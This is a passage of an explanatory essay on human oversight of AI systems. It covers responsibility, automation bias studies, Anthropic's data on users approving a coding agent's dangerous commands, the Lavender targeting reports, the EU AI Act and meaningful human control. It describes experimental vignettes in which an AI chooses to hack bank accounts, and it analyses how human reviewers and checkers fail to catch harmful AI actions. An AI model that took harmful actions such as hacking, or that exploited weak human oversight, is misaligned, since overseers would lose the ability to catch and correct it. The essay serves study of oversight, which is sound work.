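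The definition also cannot establish that the reviewer had control, because Beckers assumes it. His general scheme includes a control condition, but he takes it to be met whenever an AI system is running correctly and chooses among its possible actions. That is reasonable for his purpose of finding a definition that can be built into machines, but it leaves open whether a person who clicks without being able to tell right from wrong outputs has the right sort of control. He also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, and blame would require weighing harms and the drawbacks of acting otherwise. Refusing every output would have made the reviewer responsible for no errors, but it would also have wasted 900 good outputs.

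### Whom people see as the cause

Most people judge these cases without a formal definition. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read about a user, an AI system and hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses. They also rated how much each party was to blame and could have foreseen the outcome.

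When the user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts, participants in the first experiment rated the AI at 80 for causality and the user at 42. The second experiment varied how much the user had specified. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, the ratings were about the same as when it chose only the method. So the ratings depended much more on who chose the harmful means than on who chose the goal.

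In the third experiment, the researchers swapped the roles. An AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did it. Participants rated the person as the greater cause, at about 83 compared with about 57 for the AI. When an AI had carried out a person's instruction, they had rated the AI as the lesser cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that the results differ because people seem freer than machines to depart from their instructions.

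The fourth experiment added a developer, who had either ignored the results of security tests or never run them. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but had little effect on their ratings of the AI.

In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user who had only asked for money did nothing different, but their causality rating fell from 51 to 25. The two ratings come from groups recruited for separate experiments, so some of this large drop may reflect who took part. If the effect holds up, a company could make its users seem less responsible just by describing its product in more detail.

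These ratings are of short fictional stories in which no character was a reviewer. They are better evidence of how a jury might react than of who had control. Still, the results with the roles swapped suggest that someone who carries out a machine's decision is unlikely to get much sympathy.

### Is being able to refuse enough?

The principle that anyone who could have refused had enough control would justify this lack of sympathy. Nobody forced the reviewer to click, and she kept clicking even though she knew that about one output in ten was wrong. The company would have replaced her if she had refused, but that does not help her on Fischer's test, which leaves out new events that would have led to the release by another route. People also rightly reject the excuse of an official who stamped deportation orders all day and says he never decided anything.

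The principle is right about one decision, which is whether to take part at all. Suppose each right output does one unit of good and each wrong one does h units of harm. If the reviewer carries on as before, the net benefit is

891 − 97h

This is negative once h is above about 9.2. She can carry on if the outputs are film recommendations, but she ought to stop if they are drug doses, because a single wrong dose may outweigh hundreds of correct ones. She can work this out without being able to spot errors herself, if someone has told her the error rate. If she refused to continue, she would be responding to a moral reason and changing what happens, so she would be exercising moral control over her participation.

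But the principle says nothing about how she could choose between outputs. Suppose she can't tell them apart and approves a fraction f of them. On average she releases 100f wrong ones and 900f right ones, and the share of errors is

100f ÷ (100f + 900f) = 10%

for any f above zero. Refusing more often reduces the number of errors, but it reduces the number of good outputs in the same proportion. A patient who received a wrong dose can ask her why she went on working with such a system. It would be unfair to ask why she approved that dose and refused another, if she had no means of knowing which was wrong.

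*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) sets a more demanding standard than the power to refuse. It requires people to make all the moral decisions, with enough time, information and awareness of the situation to do so. Machines may carry out decisions that people have already made, as when a torpedo carries out a decision made by the time it left the ship. Applying this standard to the reviewer means looking at whoever gave her four seconds per output and no access to the underlying records, because that person could have made her refusals meaningful.

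### Minotaur teams

In many workplaces, machines make decisions and people carry them out. The military analyst Paul Scharre popularised the term "centaur" for a team in which people direct machines, after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that many future military teams will be closer to "minotaurs", in which an AI system directs people, after the creature with a bull's head on a human body.

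Their main reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already choose targets and plan routes, but robots struggle with mud, stairs and awkward objects. So it is often easier to replace the person who gives the orders than the one who carries the ammunition. They also give civilian examples. In Amazon's warehouses, software assigns each item a storage place so that workers can collect it quickly, and workers could not find the items without handheld devices that show them what to collect and where it is. Some lorry drivers follow routes assigned by software while sensors monitor their speed and driving, and they may receive automatic penalties.

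A lorry driver is fully an operator when she steers, brakes, or stops for a child in the road. But she doesn't decide where the lorry goes or how many hours the schedule allows. If the route is bad, she is a cause of the delay even though she didn't control the choice of route. Like the reviewer, she can refuse, but she may suffer for it.

In war, refusing an AI system's advice may also be wrong. Sparrow and Henschke point out that a system combining data from drones, satellites and helmet cameras may have a much better view than the soldier it advises. Once the system is reliable enough, a soldier who follows her own judgement instead may endanger her comrades. Sparrow and Henschke expect its advice to eventually have the force of an order. The soldier would still be free to disagree, but she would seldom have a good reason to.

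They concede that soldiers have always carried out other people's decisions, and that an officer, too, may send them to their deaths for reasons he never explains. One difference is that an officer can give reasons and ask for them. They doubt that this separates machines from human commanders as cleanly as it seems to, though they are tempted to say that a machine's power is always arbitrary because a machine cannot do this. They also admit that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn. A squad that takes its targets from an AI system looks like a minotaur, but if a human officer set the system's objectives, the larger unit looks like a centaur. The people in the squad may have little control over the choice of target while the officer has a good deal.

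Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some systems with a person in the loop are already minotaurs. Their example is C-RAM, a radar-guided gun that the US military uses against incoming rockets and shells. Under current doctrine, a person must authorise each engagement, and Scharre treats this as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke reply that if the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine, the machine is in charge. But the test should be whether she overrules the machine when it is wrong. How often she overrules it is not a good measure by itself, because if a machine is wrong once in a thousand times, a perfect supervisor would overrule it only once in a thousand times, and from a distance she would look much like someone who had stopped paying attention.

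## How well people in the loop correct AI outputs

Researchers usually test whether a supervisor who rarely overrules a machine is paying attention by planting errors in its output and counting how many she catches. She needs five things to correct an error for a good reason: time to look at the output, information to compare it with, the skill to judge it, enough attention to notice the error, and the authority to change it. People in real jobs often lack at least one of these.

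### Time to take over

Much of the evidence on how long people take to intervene comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle and then alert the driver. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of these handovers. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people take over a simulated car at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. These drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

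Experimenters generally time drivers only until they start to steer or brake. Drivers take longer to understand the traffic again, roughly 8 to 15 seconds after the alert. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and 250 to 470 metres in 8 to 15 seconds. A driver may therefore have causal control of the car well before she knows that swerving left would hit a cyclist. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers given seven, but drove worse.

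### A flag that nobody could explain

In February 2020, two days before Eyal Weizman was due to fly to Miami, the US embassy in London emailed him that his visa waiver had been revoked. Weizman founded Forensic Architecture, a research agency that investigates human rights violations. In *The algorithm is watching you*, he describes going to the embassy soon afterwards to apply for a visa. An officer told him that "the algorithm" had identified a security threat. The officer did not know what had triggered it, but suggested it might be a person Weizman knew, a place he had visited, a hotel, or some pattern among these. The officer asked for fifteen years of travel history, and said investigators could work faster if Weizman named anyone in his network who might have set off the algorithm. Weizman refused, because his work depends on people who trust him with sensitive information.

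The Intercept's *Homeland Security Algorithm Revokes U.S. Visa of War Crimes Investigator Eyal Weizman* (2020) reports that the director of Amnesty International USA called it "ludicrous" to suggest that Weizman posed a threat. The officer could not have reached that conclusion from the algorithm's flag. More time or training would not have helped, because he had nothing to check the flag against, so he asked Weizman, the man it had harmed, to supply the evidence. The officer also could not learn from the result, since keeping a traveller out of the country gives no evidence of what the traveller would have done there.

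The claim that an algorithm was involved rests on what one officer told Weizman, and it is unclear what the algorithm was. The Intercept reports that the Department of Homeland Security paid DataRobot $200,000 in 2018 to test models for spotting high-risk passengers, but it does not report that one of these models flagged Weizman. Another investigator speculated that online activists had sent in false complaints about him.

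Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people correct AI outputs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. However, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can check it. For example, an officer could investigate the claim "This traveller was in Syria in May", but a list of numerical weights would give him nothing to investigate.

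### Skill and attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing contrary evidence. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked whether an AI had correctly read a greenhouse gas figure from a table in a company report, though the researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

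A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem. Participants spent almost exactly as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, so they did not seem to suspect the wrong ones. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra step made them reject fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but an employer who worries mainly about missed errors should make errors very easy to report.

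Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

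In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the errors lowered the group's score by this much even though some doctors never saw them.

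But the comparison group in this trial received correct advice rather than no advice, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. The mammogram figures have the same limitation, as do those in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time with correct AI advice and 40.0 per cent with incorrect advice.

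To measure the harm, researchers have to know how well people do alone. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those effects stayed the same however often the AI was right, it would help on average whenever its share of correct answers, p, satisfied

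13.4p > 4.8(1 − p)

which means p above about 26 per cent. For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, the threshold is about 42 per cent. A hospital can therefore have good reason to adopt an AI whose mistakes its staff correct badly. Its patients would do better on the whole, but those who got wrong advice would do worse than if the hospital had never bought the system.

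Some researchers think laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts tasks from their own jobs found much weaker effects or none. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, including Beck and colleagues' study, but it is harder to apply to the radiologists, whose task was close to their daily work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

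### Authority to disagree

A reviewer can also notice a problem but leave it alone because she thinks her employer wants her to. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone, while others received advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

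The professionals followed both kinds of advice to the same extent. They somewhat favoured women when working alone, but favoured men when advised by the generic AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, because people often overrode the AI to suit their own preferences. These overrides did not correct the AI's discrimination.

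In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, people said their role was to represent their employer, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. All of them could have chosen the other applicant in the experiment, but whether a bank clerk feels able to do that at work depends on what happens to clerks who override the AI.

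### Why adding a person can make results worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the best-known summary of the earlier evidence. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

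It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose an AI is right with probability p. A reviewer corrects a share h of its wrong answers and spoils a share f of its right ones. After her review, the share of right answers is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

This is an improvement only if

h ÷ f > p ÷ (1 − p)

Take a reviewer who corrects half the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the right answers, so that h ÷ f is 10. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, she needs a ratio above 4, and she raises its accuracy to 86 per cent. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, she needs a ratio above 99, and she lowers its accuracy to about 94.6 per cent. She is just as good at her job in both cases. (The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error could kill someone and a spoiled answer only causes a delay, she may still be worth having.)

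The systems in those experiments are now old, and current models outperform people at many more tasks, so the unfavourable case has probably become more common. Later research has also found both kinds of mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described clinicians relying too much on AI or using it to confirm what they already thought. In other studies, clinicians dismissed AI alerts, or lost trust in the AI after seeing errors even though it was performing as well as expected.

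### Approving a coding agent's commands

Some of the best figures from outside the laboratory come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask users for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone is little evidence of how well users catch bad commands, since most of the commands are probably safe.

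Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. They caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. The drop seems to be due to habit, although the testers who reached fifty requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

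An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The people caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, an increase of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where a bad command could have harmed their work. But actual users also seem to want to stop reviewing. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share grows with experience.

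The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Claude presents a plan once, at a natural pause, and the user can compare it with what she wants, which she knows better than anyone. Commands come up for approval in the middle of something else, and judging one may require her to know what an obscure option does. People seem to be much better at reviewing when someone chooses carefully what to show them.

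### Approving targets in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for assassination (investigation by Yuval Abraham, excerpted in Longreads, 2024). Abraham's sources said that the system marked tens of thousands of Gazans, and that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

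If that is accurate, the check could detect only women whom the system had marked in error. Any man would pass, whether or not he was a fighter, and spending longer checking the person's sex would not have changed that.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In its response to the Guardian, it denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The journalists' sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily test what they say. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. The army describes its rules while the sources describe what they did, and a wartime organisation may well have strict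 rules and hurried staff. However, the accounts contradict each other on whether an AI system marked people as militants.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if reviews were this quick, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. The number of names alone would create pressure. Reviewing 30,000 names takes about 170 hours at 20 seconds each, but 15,000 hours, or 1,875 eight-hour shifts, at half an hour each. The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) excerpts a passage about a 2021 book in which an Israeli commander proposed using a machine to overcome the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

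### Matthias's dilemma

That proposal is an extreme case of a problem Matthias raised in 2004. People use learning machines where no human expert is available or fast enough. An expert who could check every output could do the work herself, so nobody would need the machine. Without such an expert, nobody is in a position to supervise it. For example, a junior doctor who could reliably tell when his biopsy system was wrong would have little need for it.

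Checking an answer often takes far less time and skill than producing it, though Matthias assumes the two take about the same. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person might try dividing by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. Verifying a proof can also be much easier than finding it, and the researchers who published GPT-6.2 Astra's work on spanning trees could verify its proof. In such cases the machine is useful because it searches, and a person can still supervise it.

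In medicine, a system's positive findings can be easier to check than its negative ones. Suppose a system reads 1,000 biopsy slides a day, marks a suspicious spot on 50 of them, and misses five cancers among the other 950. A pathologist with time for 100 slides can look at all 50 marked spots and throw out the false alarms. If she chooses her remaining 50 slides at random, she will find a missed cancer about every four days, while roughly twenty others go unseen. The designers of Matthias's system accepted extra false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, which also shifted errors to the marked slides, where a pathologist can catch them.

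This may help explain why AI works well for pointing things out. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung with AI assistance. Once an alert directs a doctor to a faint line on an image, she can often judge for herself whether the line is there.

The dilemma remains in two sorts of case. In one, the decision comes too fast for anyone to check, as when a car brakes to avoid a child. In the other, the output is a judgement that nobody can compare with the facts, like the flag on Weizman. An official can confirm that a man visited Syria, but not that he is "high-risk". Even an easy check is no use if people skip it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, though they could have recognised it by reading one line.

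### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions;
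- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. A second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of false matches, 9 per cent get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 30 per cent do when the same lookalikes fool both.

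EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they agreed to postpone the duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 14's list covers most of what a reviewer needs, and laws rarely name a cognitive bias as this one does. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy, since the doctors in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse with flawed advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a company could satisfy most of the list with reviewers who catch very few.

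### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies still give officials a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When that person fails to, they take the blame instead of the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that sold it.

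Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public should then be able to review that case and reject it.

Research since 2022 largely supports his claim that oversight often fails. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's own summary of the experiment with personnel and banking staff, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is about politics. Experiments on reviewers can't settle it, because they don't show whether an agency would have bought the same algorithm without such a rule.

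Defenders of oversight rules reasonably reply that a legal duty can be enforced. If an employer gives its reviewers four seconds per output and hides the underlying records from them, a regulator applying Articles 14 and 26 could hold the employer or its supplier responsible. Without the rules, nobody has to provide a reviewer. A human reviewer can also hear an appeal and consider facts that the system never received. But she needs information and authority to do this, and the officer who met Weizman could do little more than ask him for names.

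Green seems right about systems whose outputs nobody can check. A person who must confirm a "high-risk" label but can't investigate it can do little more than sign off on it. Where people can check outputs, his demand for evidence is a good way to improve oversight without giving up on human reviewers.

### Designs that help reviewers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy for automation bias in a randomised trial. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors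 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but the trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The doctors may have examined the doubtful cases more carefully, as the researchers hoped, or they may simply have trusted the lights. If they trusted the lights, they would be no better protected against a mistake that all the models made.

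Warning people about an AI's errors can also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease with an AI's help. Some heard that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, some heard that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and the rest heard neither. The warning about errors reduced how much of the AI's bias the students picked up. The wording evidently matters, since both statements give the same error rate.

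Anthropic's figures suggest a different division of labour, with software screening routine commands and people reviewing plans and the few important actions. The company still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People who see only a few requests a day may read them, but they will also get less practice at spotting bad ones.

Employers can deal with this by planting errors in ordinary work. Airport security already does something similar. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then shows the screener whether she caught them. This keeps her in practice, gives her feedback, and shows her employer how many she misses. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked such feedback. But planted errors can only test for faults somebody has thought of, so a benefits office could run these tests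 for years without learning that its software was flagging people who shared an address.

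## What makes human control morally meaningful

The control people need over a system before others can fairly hold them responsible for what it does is usually called meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Counting the errors a reviewer catches shows how well she does her job, but it doesn't settle what kind of control people need for it to be fair to hold them responsible.

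### Origins in the weapons debate

Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 at Article 36, a British campaign group. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy, called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token involvement. Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The group assumes that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without a clear awareness of what is going on, has no control in any substantive sense.

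The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on its meaning. Article 36 takes it to require people to reason legally and morally about each attack. But *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that others were leaving out the reference to individual attacks. Those others could have meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. Wood reports that the UN expert group on these weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. By then, writers on medicine, self-driving cars and AI in general had adopted the older phrase.

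### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control. They begin with guidance control, which requires a person to act from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. They then allow the mechanism to include things outside the person. When a commander acts through a drone, the mechanism includes the drone, its software, and the people and procedures around it. Both requirements apply to this whole arrangement.

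Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their version of responsiveness to reasons "tracking". It requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they explain with a tennis match. Someone watching television sees Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches it off and concludes that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final, which Federer won. When play resumes, he wins this year's final too. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

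A system can also be right by accident. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies without error by checking for snow in the background, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To track reasons, a system must behave differently when the reasons are different. For a weapon, this means that what the system registers must change if children are near the target, and its behaviour must change if their presence gives the commander a reason to hold fire.

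The reasons can come from people other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry, because lawmakers' reasons also count. People can also help a system meet the condition by changing its surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under human control if it has a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the ownership condition into one they call tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly blame her for those effects. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but think the weapon is more capable than it is.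 Tracing fails in this case because no one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

They think control requires both tracking and tracing. A system without tracking is like a person with a phobia, whose behaviour does not follow the reasons she recognises. A system without tracing is like a brainwashed person, whose behaviour may follow reasons very well, but the reasons are not her own.

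### One triage system in three versions

Suppose an emergency department uses software to rank arriving patients by how urgently they need a doctor.

In one version, the software has learned to put patients who arrive by ambulance first. In the records used to train and test it, 95 of every 100 urgent patients came by ambulance, so it found 95 per cent of them. When the ambulance crews go on strike, only 30 in 100 urgent patients arrive that way, and the software finds only 30 per cent. A man having a heart attack, whose wife drove him in, waits behind someone who came by ambulance with a sprained ankle. This version fails the tracking condition because the software never responded to urgency. It still meets the tracing condition, because the head of the department knows she is responsible for the software and has an unread report from the supplier that explains the fault. People can blame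 her for not reading it, but that does not mean she controlled the rankings.

In another version, the software ranks patients by pulse, breathing, blood oxygen and symptoms. It does this well if a nurse has taken the readings in the past ten minutes, as has always happened so far. The supplier's engineers know about the time limit, but they think the hospital is responsible for how it uses the product. The head of the department accepts responsibility, but the supplier's sales staff told her that old readings are fine, and she cannot check. Under the conditions of use so far, this version tracks the right reasons, and patients are getting the right priority. It fails tracing because nobody both understands the software and feels responsible for it. On the first night when the nurses are too busy to take fresh readings, the rankings will go wrong, and nobody who knows why will think it is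 their job to step in. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just that there is someone to blame afterwards.

The same software could meet both conditions with two changes. First, it calls a nurse instead of ranking a patient whose readings are more than ten minutes old. Second, although nobody approves individual rankings, the head of the department has trained with the software, sees every week which patients it ranked too low, can switch it off, and knows that she will have to answer for it.

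*In the loop, out of sync* reports experiments on how people assign blame in a similar case. Participants read about an AI triage tool that wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. In one experiment, with 520 people, the system either met both conditions or violated them. This made no significant difference to how responsible participants thought the nurse was, but violations shifted blame towards the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it. The effects were fairly small, accounting for about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain.

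In the other experiment, with 260 people, ratings of the nurse were about the same whether she was in or on the loop, but very different when she was out of it. So participants seem to have judged her mainly by whether she had a part in the process. If the tracking and tracing account is right, this can be unfair to a nurse whose system gives her no way to recognise its mistakes. Each story either met both conditions or violated both, so the results can't show which condition affected the ratings of the IT staff and the board.

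### Which reasons a system should track

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, typically a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several writers who developed the account for engineers defined reasons as intentions or plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

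Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the theories of responsibility behind the account depend on normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons all the time, but she lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop. The distinction also matters in an emergency department, where a nurse might smell alcohol on a stroke patient and take his slurred speech for drunkenness. Software that followed her beliefs rather than the facts would send him to the back of the queue instead of the front.

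However, this correction changes the conclusion about one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases. A commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If only good reasons count, the weapon fails the tracking condition, and she lacks meaningful control over an attack that went exactly as she planned.

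The best solution is probably one that Veluwenkamp proposes for a different problem. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, so a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a patient's pain is a reason to treat him soon, it is a reason for the nurse, the engineer and the board. A system that responds to that reason is not responding to any one person's reasons, so tracking can't show who is responsible. Veluwenkamp would therefore use tracking only as a standard for how the system behaves, and use tracing alone to determine responsibility. The commander would then be responsible because she understood the weapon and chose to use it, whatever it responded to.

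In the doctoral thesis *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) doubts that tracing in its present form can do this. Tracing tends to rely on what people caused and knew, and Kuilman argues that it also needs norms about who should answer for what. In the emergency department, two engineers and a manager might all understand the software and know that others could blame them, but the condition gives no way to determine which of them should have acted. Kuilman suggests that when a technology encourages certain behavior in its users, the people who profit from that influence are the most likely to be responsible for it.

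### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn tracking and tracing into properties that engineers can work with. They arrived at four, and illustrated them with self-driving cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews:

- The system has an explicit moral operating domain. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Designers should also specify where a system ought to operate and what it ought not to do.
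- People and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other. A crash is likely if the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software treats her as being in charge. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software should share an understanding of what counts as competence.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. A manager with the final say over hiring has authority, but she has little ability if she merely signs off on scores.
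- Designers and users can link each action of the system to human decisions, and the people who made those decisions knew that they were responsible for them.

The third property amounts to a simple rule:

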